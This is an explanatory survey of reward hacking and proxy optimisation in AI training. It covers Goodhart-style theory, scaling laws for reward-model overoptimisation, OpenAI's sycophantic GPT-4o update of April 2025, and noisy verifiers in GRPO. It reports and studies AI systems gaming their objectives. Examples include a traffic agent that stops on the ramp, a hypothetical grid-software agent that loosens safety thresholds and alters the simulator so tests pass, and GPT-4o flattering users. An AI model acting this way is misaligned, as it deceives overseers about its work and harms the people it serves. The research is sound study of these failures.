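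Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities cannot add up to more than 100. In their simulations, optimising any two of these features raises true utility at first but eventually lowers it below its starting level.

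If no feature can fall below zero, the value of each added feature is easy to calculate. A system that maximises the sum of J features ends with 10/√J of each, for a total of 10√J:

| Features in the proxy | Final true utility | Gain from the last feature added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – |
| 2 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 2.7 |

Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. Each extra feature adds less value than the one before and tends to be harder to measure, which suggests stopping at some point. But if true utility is already 18 before anyone optimises, fully optimising a proxy with three features lowers it, and only the complete proxy raises it.

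A crude weight does not always work as well as it did for beauty. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that include every feature but trade them off at the wrong rates. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the states in which no feature can rise unless another falls, but it can lead to any point on that frontier, depending on the rates. In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

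How much this matters depends on the shape of the frontier. The proxy 4x + y did fairly well because each additional unit of happiness required giving up more beauty than the last. If each unit of happiness always required giving up one unit of beauty, the same proxy would lead to a state with no beauty, as would a proxy that left beauty out.

Proxies can also include too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step towards its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent gets a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step, so it never goes on to the goal.

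The most useful feature to add to a proxy can change as optimisation proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of cost. At (3, 3), happiness and beauty are equally sensitive. At (4, 2), beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so a proxy that still omits it is now much worse. They prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features is a safe guide near the current state if the optimiser wastes no resources. People would have to keep revising the proxy as the state changes.

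Neth objects that finding these features requires measuring all of them and their effects on true utility, and the proxy was used because that was difficult. In practice, a rough idea of which neglected feature has suffered most may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Proxies that can never mislead

These losses depend on resource limits and on how far the optimiser goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are safe regardless of either. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect (with later rewards discounted). A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

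J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if it never scores the worse of two policies higher, though it may score them equally when one is better under the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1). A proxy that rewards only the attic, (1, 0, 0), is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Also rewarding the bedroom, (1, 1, 0), makes the proxy unhackable even though it still omits the kitchen, because it never ranks cleaning one room above cleaning two.

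Equal weights can also work when the true values are unequal. If the true rewards are (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (worth 3). Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy can safely omit details as long as together they matter less than any detail it includes.

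This works only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Under the proxy (1, 1, 0), always cleaning only the bedroom scores 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9, but its true value is 1.9. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, so it is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. If the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore points in one direction in the space of these frequencies. If the true reward and the proxy point in different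 directions, some small change in behaviour will always raise one and lower the other.

The theorem still applies if the developer considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets include small variations on a policy. A finite list of policies leaves out such variations, so the theorem does not apply to it. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

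The theorem shows that almost every proxy can mislead, but not how often or how badly. Suppose the robot's proxy values the kitchen at 0.99 instead of 1. This proxy is hackable if the robot can act at random, but any two policies it ranks wrongly differ by less than 0.01 in true value. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues accept that it is arguably too strict. A complicated policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is enough to make a proxy hackable, even though an optimiser is unlikely to find that policy and missing it harms nobody.

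Experiments are a better guide to typical losses. According to Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. They chose those proxies to study reward hacking, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary proxies fail.

### Behaviour that the data rarely covers

Developers can also leave something out unintentionally, since a learned reward model is unreliable on kinds of output that were rare in its training examples. Its average error on test data may still be very low, because those outputs are usually just as rare there.

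In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) study how this average error relates to regret, which is how far the resulting policy's true reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

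A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one kind of worthless answer makes up one in 10,000 of the test examples. The reward model gives it 1 instead of 0 and makes no other mistakes, so its average error is 0.0001. If every other answer scores below 1, optimisation leads to a policy that always gives the worthless answer and loses nearly all the possible reward. A developer who got the average error below 0.0001 would have ruled out this mistake. But if the worthless answer made up one in a million examples, the error would have to be below 0.000001. So although any given dataset has a safe level of error, no single level is safe for every dataset.

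Collecting more data of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. Another 10,000 random examples would have a 37% chance of omitting the worthless answer. That answer would appear much more often in the outputs of a partly trained model, so judgements of those outputs would be more useful. Fluri and colleagues also find that similar problems persist when developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

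Cross and colleagues give an extreme version of the argument about rare cases. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combinations. It values three of them as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With more switches, the agent's values have to match people's more closely to rule out such a proxy, because each switch doubles the number of combinations. Twenty switches have about a million. If people regard none of these as perfect, the developer can exclude every catastrophic proxy only by requiring the agent's values to differ from people's in less than one case in about a million, which means in none.

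For a world that varies continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that no test of this kind is strict enough. There is always a possible proxy that matches the true values except for a spike at the worst state, so narrow that random sampling almost never finds it. A powerful enough optimiser will go to that state. This proves only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say the proxy in their proof is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They do not estimate the probability that training would produce a catastrophic proxy.

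### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that, under certain conditions, practically every proxy leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because people cannot supply enough information to make the proxy safe.

In their model, the true reward r* gives each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. They call it consequentialist because it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The agent has no access to r* and instead has a proxy, r̂, which the designer creates from code, ratings or comparisons. The mutual information between the two, I(r*; r̂), is the number of bits the proxy conveys about the true reward, and the designer has to supply at least that many. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit.

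They define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

- V₀ is the expected true reward of the best policy that anyone could choose with no information about the environment or the true reward. An untrained robot is a typical case. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- V̄ is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises the best objective that anyone could choose without that information. Such an agent might rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary pattern. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄.

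Marklund and colleagues consider situations where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is much higher. They choose a safety threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀ and call performance below it catastrophic, so a catastrophe is clearly worse than what an ignorant agent would produce.

The theorem is about an agent that knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly. If its expected true reward is at least V†, then

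I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)), the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. The number p describes how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in, and p is the largest of these averages.

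A special case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent will be able to reach only a fraction p of them, but the designer does not know which ones. Telling the agent about one safe outcome helps little, because that outcome is probably out of reach. Divide the outcomes at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be reachable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer therefore needs a proxy whose highest-reward outcome is usually safe in every group, and each group requires about D more bits.

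If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the designer needs at least 4 million bits, or 4 million comparisons, which a large company could collect. With p at one in a trillion, the designer needs at least 4 trillion, or nearly 500 comparisons from every person alive, so no affordable level of fidelity would be enough. Even a proxy with enough bits might be unsafe, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

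Marklund and colleagues imagine a very capable coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could easily change the reward to prevent this once someone had thought of it, but they argue that there are too many such failures to list in advance. Adding a missing feature to the proxy fixes only the failures that involve that feature.

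They suggest that describing one outcome for this agent might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The designer probably needs to convey far less than terabytes. An outcome includes every log entry and prompt, and most of those details have no bearing on safety. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, it takes only about ten bits to point to a safe one, however long its full description is.

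The conditions of the theorem are also open to challenge:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Human values are not like this. A short rule against killing people covers an enormous number of outcomes.
- What people value is independent of what the agent can attain. In reality people's preferences developed in the world they live in, and many of them are for things that are already within reach.
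- The reward depends only on outcomes. The theorem does not cover an objective that forbids certain actions, such as editing the simulator.
- The designer sets the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues agree that this is not the best approach, and that an agent which keeps learning what people want would reduce the burden.
- The agent maximises the proxy exactly. Developers today usually stop training early and then deploy a model that no longer changes, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such models are safe. They also prove that a proxy with few bits can be beneficial if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

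Independence between outcomes is the most doubtful of these assumptions, and Marklund and colleagues try to relax it. In a second theorem, they sort the outcomes into independent classes, each containing outcomes with the same true reward. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable class. They argue that p may hardly change, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

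That seems doubtful for broad classes. "The grid keeps running and its engineers stay in control" describes a huge number of futures, and an agent that cannot bring about one of them can probably bring about another. If such a class is nearly always attainable, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls from trillions of bits to about four. The case against relying on better measurement therefore depends largely on whether people can briefly describe a broad class of acceptable outcomes in terms that a very capable agent cannot satisfy in an unacceptable way.

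## Learned reward models under increasing optimisation

The theory of incomplete proxies describes where optimisation ends up, but not how much optimisation a particular reward model can withstand. Measuring this requires comparing the proxy with the true objective at many points during optimisation. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so most experiments use a second, larger reward model in place of people.

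### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for later studies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

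The average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. Scores on single questions are erratic, though, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. For this question, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole and had a higher gold score than the sponge.

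If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in average gold score, R, fits these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. A higher α means a faster initial rise, and a higher β means an earlier and lower peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite there.

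Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

### Where the peak lies

The best stopping point is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β) and R* = α²/(4β).

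(The paper's caption for its chart of peak scores gives α/(2β), but that is the position of the peak, not its height.) The whole gain is gone at twice d*, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*,

and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Both curves are fairly flat near the top. A developer who overshoots d* by 20% loses 4% of the peak gain with best-of-n and 2% with reinforcement learning. Small errors in the stopping point therefore matter much less than failing to notice the peak.

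### What a larger reward model buys

Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger model came from its lower β. Gao and colleagues plot the coefficients without listing their values, but proportional changes are enough to show what an improvement is worth.

Suppose that best-of-n peaks at 6 nats and reinforcement learning at 10, and that a better reward model lowers β by 10% without changing α:

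| | Old peak | New peak | Increase in peak gain | Increase at the old stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 6 nats (1,100 candidates) | 7.4 nats (4,500 candidates) | 11% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 nats | 16 nats | 14% | 12% |

Most of the benefit comes without further optimisation. With best-of-n, the developer would have to generate four times as many candidates to gain the last percentage point.

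The formulas are not credible for large improvements. If β halved, the best-of-n peak would be twice as high, but it would occur at 24 nats, which requires about 70 billion candidates. The reinforcement learning peak would be 4.3 times as high and would occur at about 740 nats. No experiment here comes close to either point. Safer estimates come from the old stopping points, where halving β would raise the gain by 50% for best-of-n and 58% for reinforcement learning.

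Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of the language model being optimised, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both models.

### What more labels buy

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons hardly changed the error on test data, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons clearly reduced it.

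Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true values of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain in true reward is at most

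σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that an answer in the comparisons is also a possible answer to a new prompt. The proof resembles the earlier argument about choosing the best of many. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

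Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates, and by reweighting the same candidates to imitate ideal reinforcement learning. Peak true reward closely followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are constants. Linear and square-root growth in M fitted far worse.

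Under this rule, each tenfold increase in labels adds slightly less than the one before. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons adds one unit of peak reward, going to 100,000 adds another 0.88, and going to a million adds a further 0.80. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, and under it every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Under both rules, a fixed improvement requires multiplying the number of labels. The theory also implies that ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 nats of extra optimisation.

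Peak reward still grew in roughly the same way when the researchers made the labels noisy by sampling preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of the labels.

The logarithmic rule assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons before learning anything about the answers' values. Gao and colleagues consider an alternative, in which the developer collects new labels on the current model's outputs and retrains the reward model between rounds. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances d add up, k rounds raise the reinforcement learning gain at a given d by βd log k. The developer could then run each round to its own peak and get k times the gain of one round. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that it must break down for large k. Even so, the calculation gives a reason to spend a labelling budget over several rounds.

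Neither experiment measures how the gold model's judgements differ from people's. Human labellers may also prefer answers that only look right, and a proxy that reproduced their choices perfectly would then reward those answers too.

### Capability and sudden drops

Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the smooth curves might not hold for stronger ones. Earlier experiments, on small control systems rather than language models, had already found less predictable declines. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine hand-built proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In four of the five cases of reward hacking, the true reward dropped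 suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

In one traffic task, an agent controls a car joining a motorway. The true objective includes a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 25 metres per second when nobody joins, and merging would slow all 21 cars to 23 metres per second. If the joining car stops on the ramp, the average speed of the 21 cars is 23.8 metres per second, so the proxy is higher even though that car never completes its commute.

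The COVID agent's proxy covered health and the economy but omitted political cost. A larger network imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This policy scored better on the proxy because it kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it was likely to be unpopular.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Training for longer on a Riverraid proxy raised true reward at first and then lowered it. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly constant, so monitoring the proxy alone would not have revealed the decline. More capable agents sometimes did better. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned a higher game score, which was the true reward.

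In most of the nine cases, the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. A developer who tested only the smaller traffic agents would have seen a good correlation and no stopped cars.

### Newer reward models and training methods

People who train language models still typically see training reward keep climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline, according to RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. The reward model faults that language models exploit can be very simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

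Some newer methods train the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *RePO* (2025) reports that the formula of Gao and colleagues also fits one such method. The fit uses win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores, and the average margin between preferred and rejected answers instead of the KL-based distance. This supports the general shape of the curve, but the coefficients from the earlier experiments cannot be carried over because the scales are so different.

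Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that read two stories and write which is better. They trained these judges, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used them to train language models to write stories. At each step, the language model wrote two new stories for a prompt, and training made the story the judge chose more likely.

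Writer models scored substantially higher when trained with larger judges, even when the judges were already larger than the writers. Among configurations whose judges gave only a verdict, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points, and doubling the writer's size with a gain of about 176. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. These figures come from a small number of runs, and the gains were less regular with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict.

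Most runs ended below their peak, as the older curves would predict. A second test showed the opposite risk, of optimising too little. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting model from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. By their smoothed estimates, the KL divergence at the higher peak was still below 1 nat.

### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

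Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that each one ranks correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting language models, and reward models with similar accuracy produced language models of different quality.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the discrepancy. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, so an accurate reward model can still give nearly the same score to all the outputs that a language model is likely to produce. Reinforcement learning is then slow, because its speed also depends on the variance of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power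 −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the lower bound on this time ten times as long.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several proxy reward models, with another reward model as the true objective. All scores were put on a common scale. One proxy ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were compressed, with a variance of 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of the language model's own outputs correctly, and its scores had a variance of 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate proxy raised true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself.

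After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including the perfect ranker that the researchers constructed to make their point, so the negative figure is not a general rule.

The advantage of the less accurate models was also temporary. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking of responses, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. The result therefore concerns the speed of learning early in training, and is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding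 that better reward models lead to higher peaks in true reward.

Spreading out the perfect ranker's scores could have restored the lost variance. More labels would have added nothing, because it already ordered the answers correctly. Real reward models are rarely perfect, so spreading out their scores would also magnify their mistakes.

The same research group later argued in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) that some errors help. Their argument starts from a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which an output's score in the language model rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average). Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 20%, and the rest have −1. The average reward is −0.62. The rate is then 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best output and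 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre output's score rises about 17 times as fast. Training settles on the mediocre output and may stay there for a very long time.

If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, only the best output has a positive advantage, and training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long training time when the best output is rare enough at the start. For the same reason, giving partial credit to half-right answers sometimes slows learning. Developers can seldom use this deliberately on open-ended tasks, because they would need to know which outputs are mediocre and that the model can reach better ones.

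Shang and colleagues then built a measure of accuracy that ignores some errors unlikely to do harm, such as those among outputs that score below the language model's current average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

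Low variance cannot be the whole explanation, because Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal with judges that only choose between two stories. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories at every size. Yet writers trained with judges that gave only a verdict were better in seven of eight matched comparisons. Across all eight, these writers' peak scores averaged 126 Elo points higher. Training a judge for longer could also make the writer worse, and a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%.

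This result calls for caution, partly because the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The gold judge also gave only verdicts, so it may have shared the preferences of the other verdict-only judges. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated stories from that side had the same opening line. The writers may have been exploiting a preference of the gold judge that few readers would share.

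Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a weak predictor of how useful a reward model will be in training. A short trial run is more informative, but it can favour a reward model that improves the policy quickly at first, even if the policy's performance then peaks early.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail about the rewards and the tests.

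OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

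A small weight on user feedback can reverse a ranking. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. The candid answer has the higher combined reward only if user feedback has less than a quarter of the total weight. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

The company had several chances to catch the problem before release:

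- Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those that decided on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it.
- Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

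OpenAI put the favourable figures ahead of the experts' unease and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions, so an answer that pleased people without helping them would do well on both. Testing more users would have made the result more precise without correcting this fault. The experts' impressions were vague but broadly correct, and their errors were less correlated with the reward's.

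The case is weaker evidence about causes because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and let volunteers try some models earlier. It also committed to blocking a release if proxy measurements or expert judgement indicated a problem, even when A/B test results were good.

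## Automatic checkers and the errors that matter

A verifier's errors are easier to study than a learned reward model's. Researchers can take a nearly perfect checker, add errors of a chosen kind and rate, and track the true accuracy of a model as it trains on the faulty rewards.

The damage from checker errors varies widely. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and final accuracy fell by less than four points. Egashira and colleagues used a checker whose only fault was accepting any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

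### How random errors enter the training signal

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided here by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

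Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, and that its errors depend on nothing else. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If a share p of the answers is wrong, the average reward in a large group is

q = (1 − p)(1 − b) + pa.

Subtracting q leaves right answers p(1 − a − b) above the average and wrong answers (1 − p)(1 − a − b) below it. With a perfect verifier these distances would be p and 1 − p. Random errors therefore shrink both by the same factor,

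J = 1 − a − b.

Statisticians know J as Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts answers at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* (2020) derived the same factor for an older kind of reinforcement learning.

The earlier example of random error, with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, has a J of 0.7. If the model answers 25% of questions correctly, the average reward is 0.275. On average, right answers earn 0.525 more than that and wrong ones 0.175 less, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under a perfect verifier. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the comparison little, because the standard deviation is 0.447 instead of 0.433. The resulting gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is 68% of the gap under a perfect verifier.

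Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this to a whole training run. In their model the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and noise only delays this. If J is zero, the model drifts, and if J is negative, right answers die out.

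This means the effect of random errors can be measured in extra computing time. If σ stays the same, a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs twice as many training steps as a perfect one. Raising J from 0.5 to 0.7 saves about 29% of the steps, which is worthwhile if it costs less than running those steps.

### A threshold at J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems with extensive unit tests, and randomly reversed test results to produce chosen error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem, and they repeated every setting five times. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems with the original tests. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of these.

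| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The effect of training changed at J = 0, as the theory predicts. At zero, the model's performance hardly changed, and just below zero it collapsed almost completely. The collapse may be partly an artefact, because the training software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, and failing models tend to write longer answers. Above zero, the improvement over this fixed number of steps was roughly proportional to J. A J of 0.7 produced 73% of the full eight-point gain, and the two settings with a J of 0.3 produced 40% and 23%.

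At the same J, false positives weaken the signal more than false negatives do because of their effect on the standard deviation, σ. When only 12.8% of answers are right and the verifier accepts no wrong ones, acceptance is rare, so an accepted answer stands far above its group. If the verifier instead accepts 70% of wrong answers, acceptance is common and an accepted answer stands out much less. By the formula J/σ, the signal is 2.3 times as strong in the first case. With groups of only eight, the advantage shrinks to about 25% (if all problems are equally hard), because nearly three in four groups in the first case contain no accepted answer.

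By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once the model answers more than half the questions correctly. Rad and colleagues cite their result as support for a different part of their theory, on how fast the last errors disappear, but that part favours verifiers without false negatives, which conflicts with that result. Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B on easier problems, and its accuracy was above 50% for much of the run. It ended at 80.0% with random false negatives at a rate of 50%, and at 87.4% with random false positives at the same rate. It is therefore unsafe to assume that random false positives are always worse than random false negatives.

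These experiments stopped after two passes through the data, so they also did not show that noisy training eventually catches up with clean training. With a KL penalty, it would not catch up even in theory, because the penalty balances a weaker signal sooner. Random errors then lower the final accuracy as well as slow the training.

### Flipped groups, flipped answers and wrong keys

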